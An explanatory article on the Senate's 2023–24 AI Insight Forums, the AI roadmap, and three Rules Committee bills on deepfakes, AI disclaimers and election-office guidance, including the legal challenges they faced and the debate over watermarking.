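# The Senate Rules Committee's AI election bills in Schumer's AI Insight Forums and 2024 roadmap

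## The forums, the roadmap and the three election bills

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, set out to get Congress to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Between September and December, he and three colleagues held nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 they published a 31-page report, "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", usually called the roadmap, which left Senate committees to write the laws. The same day, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration approved three bills on AI in elections. One would have banned deceptive AI-made media about candidates for federal office, another would have required a notice on political ads made with AI, and the third would have ordered voluntary guidance for election offices. None became law.

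The main worry behind the bills was deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something.

### Why Schumer added forums to hearings

Schumer's partners were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the AI Working Group. They started by writing to the other senators on 6 June 2023 to announce three senators-only briefings, the last a classified one on national security, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). A Senate leader usually leaves this kind of work to individual senators or committees, as Jalonick (2023) pointed out in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*.

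Schumer set out his goals and argued for a new approach at a Washington think tank on 21 June 2023 (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and "foundations" meant democratic ones, including elections. In hearings, he said, witnesses read opening statements and each senator gets five minutes of questions, which jump from one issue to the next. He argued that the technology would have moved on by the time Congress acted that way. He wanted developers, critics, unions and civil rights groups to argue with each other at one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months". One of his near-term examples was fabricated footage of candidates, which he thought could discredit elections as early as 2024.

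Under Schumer's plan, the committees would remain the "key drivers" of AI policy, and he named Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Rules Committee, among the chairs he was relying on. Axios (2023) also reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation. The division of labour seems to have been looser at this stage than it later became, since Jalonick described the four senators as working to write legislation themselves. The order of work was clearer by the first forum, on 13 September. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said senators would listen and learn, and then "rely on our committees to lead the way".

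The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also justified the arrangement in the roadmap on the grounds that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, which senators moderated and all other senators were invited to attend. The group then identified points where it saw agreement and encouraged the relevant committees to act on them. The roadmap had no legal force. The fifth forum, on 8 November 2023, covered elections, and its 18 participants included state election officials, staff from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and free-speech lawyers.

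### The Rules Committee and the path of a bill

Elections, at least, clearly belonged to the Rules Committee. The Senate's rules, which Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* reproduces, give it jurisdiction over "Federal elections generally", meaning elections for president, vice president and Congress. States and localities run the voting, but Congress can regulate federal campaigns, and the committee handles campaign finance law in the Senate.

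At a hearing on 27 September 2023, Klobuchar noted that hers was the only committee on which both Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, served (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). She credited the two leaders' support with getting an earlier election law, the Electoral Count Reform Act, passed, and hoped that would happen again. Democrats held nine seats on the committee and Republicans eight, with Deb Fischer of Nebraska as the senior Republican. Schumer came to the hearing and described the forums as a supplement to the committee's work.

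By then Klobuchar had a three-part plan to ban the most egregious fakes, require disclaimers on other AI-made ads, and spell out the power of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to deal with deceptive AI ads. Her committee approved bills for the first two parts. It did not approve a separate bill for the third, and the package's third bill instead covered guidance for election offices.

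A Senate bill normally goes first to a committee, which may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. If they approve it, the committee reports it to the full Senate and it goes onto the calendar, a list of bills the Senate may take up. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* shows the deepfake bill reaching the calendar on the day of the markup. The Senate doesn't have to debate a bill on the calendar, and the majority leader largely decides which bills come to the floor. A bill can pass quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any one senator can block that, and the slower route usually takes 60 votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it, all before the two-year Congress ends.

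The main dates run as follows:

- **21 June 2023:** Schumer gives the SAFE Innovation speech.
- **12 September 2023:** Klobuchar introduces the deepfake bill with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and three others.
- **27 September 2023:** The Rules Committee holds its hearing on AI and elections.
- **8 November 2023:** The elections forum meets.
- **6 and 11 March 2024:** Klobuchar introduces the disclaimer bill with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and then the guidelines bill with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.
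- **15 May 2024:** The AI Working Group publishes the roadmap, and the Rules Committee approves all three bills.
- **31 July 2024:** An attempt to pass election bills on the Senate floor fails.

The deepfake bill came a day before the first forum, so it cannot have come out of the forums. The other two bills came four months after the elections forum, although Klobuchar had already described the disclaimer idea in September, when a House version existed.

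### What the bills would have done

At the markup the committee replaced the whole text of each bill with an amended version. Those versions are the ones that count here.

As reported, the deepfake bill, S. 2770 (U.S. Senate, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2023), would ban any person, political committee or other entity from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It would also cover deceptive media in public communications that refer to a federal candidate and support or attack one.

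The ban applies only to clips that AI generated or altered and that look or sound authentic. A clip is deceptive if a reasonable person, considering its quality and the channel it appeared on, would get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the unaltered original, or would believe that someone said or did something they didn't. The ban also uses the word "materially" without defining it, so a court would have to decide whether it adds anything.

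This bill is a prohibition, though some press accounts mistakenly call it a disclaimer rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* lists prohibitions and disclaimers as different kinds of proposal. Under the bill, a campaign could not run a deceptive clip simply by labeling it. The clip might fall outside the bill's definition if the label were so prominent that no reasonable person would believe the clip, but the bill does not guarantee this. The confusion may come from the news exemption, which does depend on a disclosure. Broadcasters and streaming services could show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question. Newspapers, magazines and news sites could publish one if they stated that it misrepresented the candidate. Satire and parody are exempt without any notice.

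Enforcement would fall mainly to the candidates. A candidate whose voice or likeness appeared in a banned clip could ask a federal court to stop its distribution, and that request would take priority over other cases. The candidate could also sue for damages, and the court could add legal fees. The candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The committee also removed a clause from the original bill that would have made every violation defamation per se, a category in which the law generally presumes harm. Because the ban would be part of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the FEC could presumably enforce it too, although the bill describes only the candidates' lawsuits.

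The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), the disclaimer bill (S. 3875), would require anyone who pays for a political ad containing an image, audio or video "substantially generated" by AI to say so in the ad, whether or not the ad is deceptive. The phrase means that generative AI created or materially altered the item. Cropping, colour correction and similar touch-ups do not count if they leave a reasonable person's understanding unchanged. The requirement would not cover AI-written text.

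The duty would cover broadcast, print, billboards, mail, telephone banks and the internet. It would apply to ads that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate, ads that ask for contributions, and any ad that refers to a candidate and runs between 120 days before a primary and the general election. Using a candidate's voice or likeness counts as a reference. An audio ad could satisfy the duty with a spoken notice of at least four seconds naming whoever paid for it, while a video with sound would need the spoken notice plus written text on screen throughout. The bill has no exemption for satire. The FEC could impose fines of up to $50,000 per ad, and an advertiser who failed to answer a complaint in time would be treated as admitting the facts alleged.

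The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), S. 3897, would give the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices, 60 days to issue voluntary guidelines on AI. The commission would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The guidelines would cover the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, cybersecurity, how AI-generated information affects the sharing of accurate election information (and how offices should respond), and disinformation that undermines trust. The bill would place no requirements on campaigns or voters. The Rules Committee added a study of how AI was used in the 2024 federal elections, due by 5 November 2025, after which the commission would update its guidelines.

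### The Biden robocall under each bill

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of people in the state answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance used commercial software to record it in a cloned voice for $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls, with a caller ID showing the phone number of someone running a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, an offence that does not depend on a call's content.

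The deepfake bill would very probably have made the call illegal, because it was synthetic audio that a reasonable listener would take for Biden, and Kramer knew what he was sending. The best test of the bill's wording is his state trial, where a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports his lawyers' arguments that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. (Biden had stayed off the ballot and won as a write-in.) Neither argument would help much against the bill, which covers a candidate's voice whether or not anyone speaks the name, and requires only that the person be a candidate for federal office, as Biden was. Purpose would be harder to prove. Kramer testified that he wanted to give a wake-up call about AI, and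 Biden would have had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the aim was to influence an election. The script would have been good evidence of that, since it told people that their vote made no difference that Tuesday.

The bill's remedies fit the case less well. The last call went out at 7:12 on the same Sunday evening, so no court order could have stopped the calls. Voters who received the call could not have sued under the bill. Three of them won $22,500 in a separate federal case brought by the League of Women Voters, but Kramer has refused to pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

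Under the disclaimer bill, the same call would have been lawful with a notice. The bill would have covered it because it went out by telephone bank, used a candidate's voice and fell inside the 120 days. Kramer would have had to say that the call was generated with AI, which would have revealed the deception but left in the advice to stay home. Without the notice, he would have faced an FEC fine of up to $50,000 for each "covered communication". The whole batch of calls probably counts as one, because the bill lists breadth of distribution as a factor in setting the fine, so the cap would have been far below the FCC's $6 million.

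The guidelines bill might have given New Hampshire's election offices some advice on responding to a false message about voting, but it would not have affected Kramer.

### The Trump-Fauci images under each bill

The other example, described in Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills*, is from 2023, when Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated images that purported to show Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease chief. DeSantis and Trump were both seeking the Republican nomination, and Fauci was unpopular with many Republican voters because of the pandemic.

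The fake pictures of Trump embracing Fauci are close to the main kind of case the deepfake bill was meant to cover, and Klobuchar cited them when she explained the bill at the September 2023 hearing. Trump was a federal candidate, the embrace never happened, and DeSantis's campaign spread the pictures to hurt him. The bill would have let Trump sue, but not Fauci, because he wasn't a candidate. DeSantis's lawyers might have invoked the exemption for satire, though it doesn't easily fit pictures designed to pass as real. A newspaper could still have printed the pictures with a statement that they were fake.

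It is unclear whether the disclaimer bill would have required a label on the fake. The 120-day window before the first Republican contest, the Iowa caucuses of 15 January 2024, opened on 17 September 2023. Klobuchar was already citing the fake ten days later, so the campaign may well have released it before the window opened. If so, the ad would have needed a label only if it expressly urged people to vote against Trump or asked for money. The committee's amendment also tied the requirement to spending on the ad, so a campaign could argue that it didn't cover material simply posted on the campaign's own account.

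The guidelines bill would not have affected the images, which contained no information about how or where to vote. At most, the Election Assistance Commission might have mentioned them in its study of the 2024 elections.

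## The dispute over banning and labelling AI election content

Both sides of the Senate debate, including Deb Fischer, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, agreed that deepfakes were a problem. Fischer and Amy Klobuchar disagreed about how much ordinary political speech the deepfake and disclaimer bills would cover, and about whether Congress should make these rules at all.

### The case for the bills

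The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024) contains Klobuchar's fullest argument for the deepfake bill, which she made on the Senate floor on 31 July 2024. She said voters can't make a decision if they don't know who they are watching. She cited a fake video of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, and warned that foreign governments could also spread such clips. Roll Call reported that Schumer worried at the May markup that people would stop believing election results if deepfakes were everywhere.

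Timing was a large part of the case for the bills. A fake that appears just before a vote, as the Biden robocall did, leaves little time for a correction, and the election is not rerun. With fewer than 100 days left before the general election, Klobuchar argued that the election bills could not wait for the rest of Congress's work on AI.

She also argued that the country could not rely on technology companies' voluntary commitments. Her best example was a video that Elon Musk had shared the previous weekend on X, his social network, which used a copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), Klobuchar said that X's own rules called for a disclaimer and that the video had none. OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce endorsed the deepfake bill, and she said such companies wanted to be able to point to a law when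 they took a fake down.

Klobuchar listed 18 states with laws on AI in elections, up from at least 14 in May. Minnesota and Texas had banned deepfakes of candidates, and most of the others required disclaimers. The list included Florida's law, signed by Ron DeSantis, whose own campaign had circulated the fake Trump-Fauci images. Montana, which was not on the list, passed a law in 2025, bringing the total to at least 19 states. The current total is probably higher, since Klobuchar expected about half the states to end up with such laws. Courts have blocked some of the state laws.

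Klobuchar cited her Republican cosponsors mainly as evidence that the bills were moderate. She said Josh Hawley would not put his name to anything "radical or broad". Susan Collins also backed the deepfake bill, and Lisa Murkowski backed the disclaimer bill. Their support makes it hard to call the bills a purely Democratic project, but it doesn't settle whether a court would uphold them.

### Fischer's objections

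At the markup, Fischer called the two bills "over-inclusive" and said they would "sweep in previously unregulated speech that goes beyond deepfakes". On the Senate floor, she added that the deepfake bill would cover ads made with common image and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would discourage people from speaking.

In *Testimony*, a letter to the committee from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024) wrote that the deepfake bill might cover using software to remove a candidate's wrinkles, using a filter to give a clip ominous lighting, or adding an American flag behind a candidate's picture. The bill's "reasonable person" test seems to exclude most of these edits, since smoother skin, for example, would rarely give anyone a fundamentally different impression of a candidate.

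The letter was more persuasive on lawsuits. Partisans often disagree about what is deceptive, so a candidate could sue over an unflattering clip and tie up a rival in court, even with a weak case. Klobuchar answered that the bill exempted satire and news and was "for the worst of the worst". Those exemptions would protect a comedian, but they offer less protection to an ordinary campaign whose attack ad is neither satire nor news.

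Fischer was right that the bills would extend regulation to new speech. Czerniawski and Blackburn pointed out that the FEC can currently regulate only the paid political speech of independent speakers, but the deepfake bill would also cover unpaid posts by private citizens. Supporters could reply that a convincing fake does the same damage whether or not anyone paid to show it.

Fischer argued that the disclaimer bill echoed two older proposals that had failed because they burdened free speech. The Honest Ads Act would have extended disclosure rules for broadcast political ads to the internet, and the DISCLOSE Act would mainly have made political groups reveal their large donors. The comparison with the Honest Ads Act is fair, since the disclaimer bill would also regulate online ads, including some that merely mention a candidate. The comparison with the DISCLOSE Act is weaker, because the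 disclaimer bill would not make anyone name donors. The failure of the earlier bills also does not show that they were unconstitutional. Fischer similarly complained that the deepfake bill recycled parts of the For the People Act, a broad Democratic elections bill.

Klobuchar defended the disclaimer bill mainly by pointing to the word "substantially", which she said excluded minor changes such as a different hair colour. She added that the exclusions for touch-ups came from feedback at a committee hearing. These limits address most of the complaint about everyday editing software, but not the complaint about regulating more ads.

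The remaining objection was that the bills would "federalize" an issue that belonged to the states. Fischer said she supported states' efforts to regulate their own elections. On this view, the state laws that Klobuchar cited were a reason for Congress not to legislate.

Klobuchar replied that the bills covered only candidates for federal office and left the states' rules for their own elections alone. That addresses state races, such as those for governor, but state law can matter in federal races too. New Hampshire, for example, prosecuted Steve Kramer over a presidential primary. Both bills would have amended federal campaign finance law, which overrides some state law on federal elections, so they might have displaced some state deepfake rules in those races.

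### Whether the First Amendment protects a deepfake

Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, made the most detailed legal case against the deepfake bill. He presented it to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration in September 2023, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

Cohn began with *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received a military medal. The justices split over the reasoning but rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation are unprotected because they involve more than falsehood. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and defamation requires harm to a reputation, but the deepfake bill required neither.

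Cohn then separated lies about how to vote from lies about candidates. Courts have let governments punish the first kind, such as robocalls telling people in Black neighbourhoods that the police and debt collectors would use mail-in voters' personal information. Existing laws against such lies apply whether or not AI is used, so he saw little need for new ones. Part of the Biden robocall arguably falls into the first category, because it implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

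Lies about candidates are much harder to punish. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Cohn thought the deepfake bill would fail for several reasons:

- **Evidence of harm:** Deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election, he said, and polarised voters tend to distrust material that attacks their own candidate.
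- **True messages and opinions:** The bill looked at whether a clip had changed, and not at whether the ad's overall message was false. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut part of a Barack Obama speech to make him seem to belittle business owners, and defended the result as a fair account of his views. The same edit made with AI could have been illegal.
- **Reach:** The ban covered a clip sent to a few friends as well as one broadcast to millions, and it applied all year round.
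- **Gaps:** The same deception made with ordinary editing software would remain legal, and foreign propagandists would be hard to reach.
- **Counterspeech:** Candidates can answer a fake by telling the truth about it, which restricts nobody's speech.

He also warned that no technology could reliably detect whether AI had made a clip, so candidates could sue over almost any edited footage they disliked.

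The committee's later amendments addressed only some of these objections. They removed the defamation clause, which Cohn had called absurd because it would cover fakes that flattered a candidate. They did not add a time limit or extend the ban to fakes made without AI. Klobuchar maintained that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly enough to survive in court. The satire exemption helps, but it wouldn't protect a serious attack ad like Romney's.

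Cohn's point about evidence looked weaker after the New Hampshire robocall, but his point about timing is harder to answer. He acknowledged that courts have hinted they might accept limits close to an election, when there is little time to reply. That is also when the supporters' argument about irreversible harm is most convincing, so a ban covering only the last few weeks of a campaign would have fitted it better than one without a time limit.

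### Labels, tools and the media exemption

Klobuchar thought the disclaimer bill was legally safer because the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. Cohn replied that the Court had accepted voters' interest in knowing who funds campaigns and ads, which is different from an interest in knowing how an ad was made. He argued that knowing an ad used AI was no more informative to voters than knowing the brand of camera used to film it.

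That comparison doesn't work well for a cloned voice, where a voter needs to know whether the candidate said the words. It works better for AI-made scenery. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a California ad in which Governor Gavin Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor. Hardly anyone would mistake the ad for real footage, so the deepfake bill's approach would not ban it. A rule like the disclaimer bill's would still require a notice if applied to such a race.

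Cohn also feared that if nearly every ad carried an AI label, the labels would become useless and dishonest ads would be harder to spot. He was criticising an earlier bill that covered ads made even partly with generative AI, and the word "substantially" in the later bill makes the problem much smaller. Czerniawski and Blackburn objected on practical grounds that the four-second spoken notice would take up two-fifths of a ten-second ad, on top of existing notices about who paid for it.

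Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to the focus on AI itself. In *AI, Elections & Democracy*, her statement for the elections forum, Huddleston (2023) argued that the harm usually comes from a person misusing the technology, and that lawmakers should first check whether existing law covers the misuse. Campaigns can use AI to translate material, add captions or remove a disruption from a shot, none of which deceives anyone. She preferred to let society adapt and companies try different rules, such as Google's requirement that political advertisers disclose AI use.

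The deepfake bill partly fits her position, because it would punish people who knowingly distribute deceptive material and would not cover captions or translations. But legality would still depend on the tool used, since a fake made by hand would be lawful. The disclaimer bill is further from her position because it would require labels on honest ads too. Klobuchar responded to the rest of her argument by saying that company rules are voluntary, and the missing label on the Harris video supported Klobuchar's point.

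Another dispute concerned who counts as the press. Czerniawski and Blackburn said the deepfake bill protected established media but not bloggers and independent journalists, although the FEC has long treated bloggers and other digital publishers as media. The bill's exemption covers news websites, so some bloggers would probably qualify. Someone who exposed a fake on a personal social media account would have less protection. Their best defence might be that a clearly debunked clip no longer deceives a reasonable person, but they could have to argue that in court.

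### Why Fischer backed the guidelines bill

Fischer's objections did not apply to the guidelines bill, because it did not regulate political speech and states could ignore its voluntary guidance. At the markup, she said the country would benefit from learning how AI could help election workers keep elections secure.

Americans for Prosperity opposed even this bill. Czerniawski and Blackburn thought it would duplicate existing work, because the Election Assistance Commission had published an AI toolkit in August 2023 and a guide to AI and cybersecurity in April 2024. They also suspected that voluntary guidance would become compulsory in practice. The first complaint has some merit, although the bill's study of the 2024 elections would not have duplicated either publication.

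### What the courts have decided about state laws

The federal bills never became law, so no court has ruled on them, but several courts have considered similar state laws. Federal trial judges in California and Montana have ruled against such laws on free-speech grounds. Minnesota's ban has survived so far, for reasons mostly unrelated to free speech.

The Harris video that Klobuchar complained about led to two of the cases. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted it on YouTube on 26 July 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts that he labelled it a parody and disclosed the digital editing, but that Musk shared it without either disclosure. Klobuchar told the Senate that the deepfake bill would not ban the video, since it was parody, but that the video should carry a disclaimer. But the disclaimer bill might not have required one, because it applied to paid political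 ads and Musk had simply posted the video.

California's AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked it in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In the 2025 ruling, he accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the Biden robocall and research on how deepfakes affect voters, which conflicts with Cohn's doubts about the evidence.

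Mendez agreed with critics like Cohn on almost everything else. He reasoned that defamation and privacy law already gave victims a remedy, and that fact-checking and counterspeech were less restrictive than the California law. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter, but Mendez found that the state had not shown the alternatives would fail. He also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one, and that anyone who received a fake could sue. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

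The deepfake bill avoids some of these faults. Only the depicted candidates could sue, which is close to a narrower design Mendez suggested, though he would have limited it to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. The bill treats flattering and damaging fakes alike, and satire would need no label. But it would still restrict speech based on its content, give news organisations special treatment and apply all year. A judge who followed Mendez's reasoning on counterspeech would probably strike it down too.

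His ruling also points to a legal risk for the disclaimer bill. California exempted satire only if it carried a notice, and Mendez held that this forced comedians to speak and that the notice could fill the whole screen. A compulsory label, he wrote, "would kill the joke". He applied strict scrutiny to the requirement rather than the easier test courts use for campaign finance disclosures. Without a satire exemption, the disclaimer bill would be vulnerable wherever it covered a satirical ad. The outcome is less certain for ordinary campaign ads. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) noted that a separate California law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI use in ads, remained in force after the October 2024 order. That law is much closer to the disclaimer bill, but the order did not rule on it.

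On 5 August 2025, Mendez struck down another California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content. He said that "the whole statute is preempted", meaning that federal law overrode it (Adams, 2025, *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*). The ruling has little bearing on the Senate bills, because Congress can change federal law and the deepfake bill contained no similar duty for platforms.

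Minnesota's ban is closer to the deepfake bill, and Klobuchar cited her home state as an example. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, sharing a deepfake there within 90 days of an election or party convention is a crime if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted the Harris video, asked for an order blocking the law, but the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused on 9 February 2026.

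The appeals court ruled against Franson because she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for it to be blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because Minnesota's definition covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and he had labelled his video a parody. The deepfake bill has a similar test, so the ruling is somewhat reassuring for people who clearly label their parodies. It doesn't show that the ban is constitutional. The state could still lose, because the same court ruled against it in 2014 over a law on false claims about ballot questions, a decision Cohn relied on heavily.

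Musk's company X has separately challenged the Minnesota law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino threw out its claim under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, without deciding the free-speech claim. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state's attorney general has since asked the court to dismiss an amended version of the case.

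A 2025 Montana law required disclosures on deepfakes in campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A political group run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, had sent out mailers with doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Her order is preliminary and, according to Lutey (2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*), protects only Bartel and his group.

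In *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, Ibrahim (2026) links the finding to the law's focus on media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. If that was the main problem, the disclaimer bill would avoid it, because it would require a notice on positive and negative ads alike. Montana also exempted satire, and the state's campaign regulator dismissed the complaints against Bartel's mailers on that basis on 20 August. Watters still found that Bartel had good reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints and how the regulator had handled them. This is less encouraging for the deepfake bill, and it supports Fischer's point that vague rules can discourage lawful speech even when an exemption eventually works.

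## How far the forum and the roadmap backed the bills

Schumer's group discussed elections at its fifth forum, on 8 November 2023, eight weeks after Klobuchar introduced the deepfake bill. The 18 invited participants included Ari Cohn and Jennifer Huddleston, so the senators heard from sceptics of new AI rules as well as supporters. Schumer and Rounds led an hour on the risks to elections, and Schumer and Young led an hour on how AI could improve democracy.

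### Support for the bills at the forum

Schumer began by praising Klobuchar for leading "two bipartisan bills" on AI in political ads, and added that more would have to be done (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). One was the deepfake bill, and the other was presumably the REAL Political Ads Act, Klobuchar's May 2023 forerunner of the disclaimer bill. "Bipartisan" overstated the support for that act, since *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists only Democrats as her partners on it (Miller, 2023). Schumer also credited Deb Fischer, who opposed both the ban and the disclaimers at the markup six months later.

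Schumer's closing remarks mentioned neither bill. He said the goal "was not to leave with a single solution", and his takeaways were that AI posed serious risks to elections, that both parties and the private sector would have to work on guardrails, and that time was short (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He was more specific with reporters afterwards, saying he saw "a lot of favorability" for the ban on deceptive AI ads but that the consensus wasn't "universal" (Lima-Strong, *Schumer previews plan to tackle AI in elections, privacy*, 2023).

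Klobuchar told reporters that Microsoft, Meta and Google had endorsed her bill during the forum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy*. Microsoft's support for the deepfake bill is well established, because Miller also reports it, but Meta's and Google's positions are less clear. The Examiner described the bill as a disclaimer rule, so the two companies may have been backing labels rather than a ban. Google had already announced that it would require political advertisers to disclose AI use, and Meta announced a similar rule on the day of the forum.

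The day before the forum, the trade association TechNet (2023) wrote to the four senators in support of a narrower measure, in which the FEC would declare that an existing rule against fraudulent misrepresentation covered deceptive AI content. This would have needed no new law, but it would have applied only to candidates and their agents, while the deepfake bill also covers outside groups and private citizens.

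Despite the endorsements, Klobuchar said the bill needed more sponsors before it could get a markup. Schumer promised legislation in "months", and repeated the promise after the seventh forum three weeks later. Klobuchar expected to work on AI bills early in 2024, and said of elections, "If there's one thing we better get done soon, I think it's that" (Axios' *Klobuchar OpenAI chaos signals need for regulation*, 2023).

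Some participants asked for rules much like those in her bills. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who then ran the Stanford Internet Observatory, wanted Congress to ban generative AI from regulated political ads (Stamos (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). That ban would have been stricter than the deepfake bill, which would still allow honest uses. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, proposed requiring labels on paid political material that used AI to show candidates or events in substantially misleading ways (Norden (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*). The disclaimer bill goes further because it would also require labels on ads that aren't misleading.

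Neither idea appears in the forum summary that the four senators later attached to the roadmap. The summary lists watermarking, voter education about where content comes from, and the use of AI to help run elections.

### The watermarking debate

A watermark is a signal placed in an image, recording or video, here to mark it as AI-made. Content provenance is a record of who made a file and how it has changed since. Andy Parsons, who ran Adobe's work on the subject, described the company's preferred system, Content Credentials, in his written statement (Parsons (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

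The creator's software attaches a digitally signed record to the file. The record can include the creator's name, the date, the tools used and the edits made. Viewers see a small icon and can click it to read the record. If someone tampers with the file, the signature reveals it. If someone strips the record out, for instance by taking a screenshot, an invisible watermark or a search for matching images can sometimes recover it.

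Parsons thought this was better than simply labelling content "AI", because most content would soon contain some AI-made pixels. He gave the example of a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a real photo of herself shaking hands with voters. The label would tell voters little about whether to trust the picture, while a record of the edits would let them judge for themselves. (The disclaimer bill's exception for minor changes would probably cover this photo anyway.)

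Creators choose whether to use Content Credentials, which is an obvious weakness because someone faking a candidate's voice is unlikely to attach a record of how it was made. Parsons wanted Congress to require provenance in online campaign material and to stop platforms from removing it. Voters would then learn to distrust important material without a record. But that would work only if nearly everyone used the system, and until then voters could doubt genuine footage from a bystander's phone. Stamos raised the related problem that people might wrongly trust fakes made with open-source tools that don't add watermarks.

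Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League had once run Facebook's election integrity work on political ads. She challenged Adobe over AI-made images of the Israel-Gaza conflict, which the Australian news outlet Crikey had found it selling. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic when it licensed them, but Eisenstat told Miller that this didn't stop all the harm once they spread online. In her submission (Eisenstat (2023), in *Written Statement*), she called such measures crucial but pointed out that they did nothing about the recommendation systems that spread misleading posts.

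Amy Cohen, who led the National Association of State Election Directors, argued in her written statement that a watermark would do little unless voters could read it unaided, since most would not check an image if that took technical knowledge. She thought audio was especially difficult because a listener can't look for clues such as extra fingers, and she imagined a robocall in the voice of a state's chief election official. The deepfake bill would not have covered that call unless the official was also a candidate for federal office.

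The Biden robocall, about ten weeks later, supported Cohen's point. People who answered the phone had no icon to click, so a provenance record would not have helped them, though a watermark might have helped investigators. A spoken notice like the one in the disclaimer bill would have reached every listener, but only if Steve Kramer had obeyed the law. The proposed AI Labeling Act would combine Cohen's approach with Parsons's by requiring both visible and machine-readable disclosures (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

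### What the roadmap proposed for elections

The roadmap's section on elections is three sentences long. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged the relevant committees and AI companies to advance "effective watermarking and digital content provenance" for election content. It also encouraged companies to put "robust protections" in place before the election against AI content that is "objectively false", while protecting First Amendment rights. It commended the Election Assistance Commission's AI toolkit and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's election security resources, and suggested that states consider using them.

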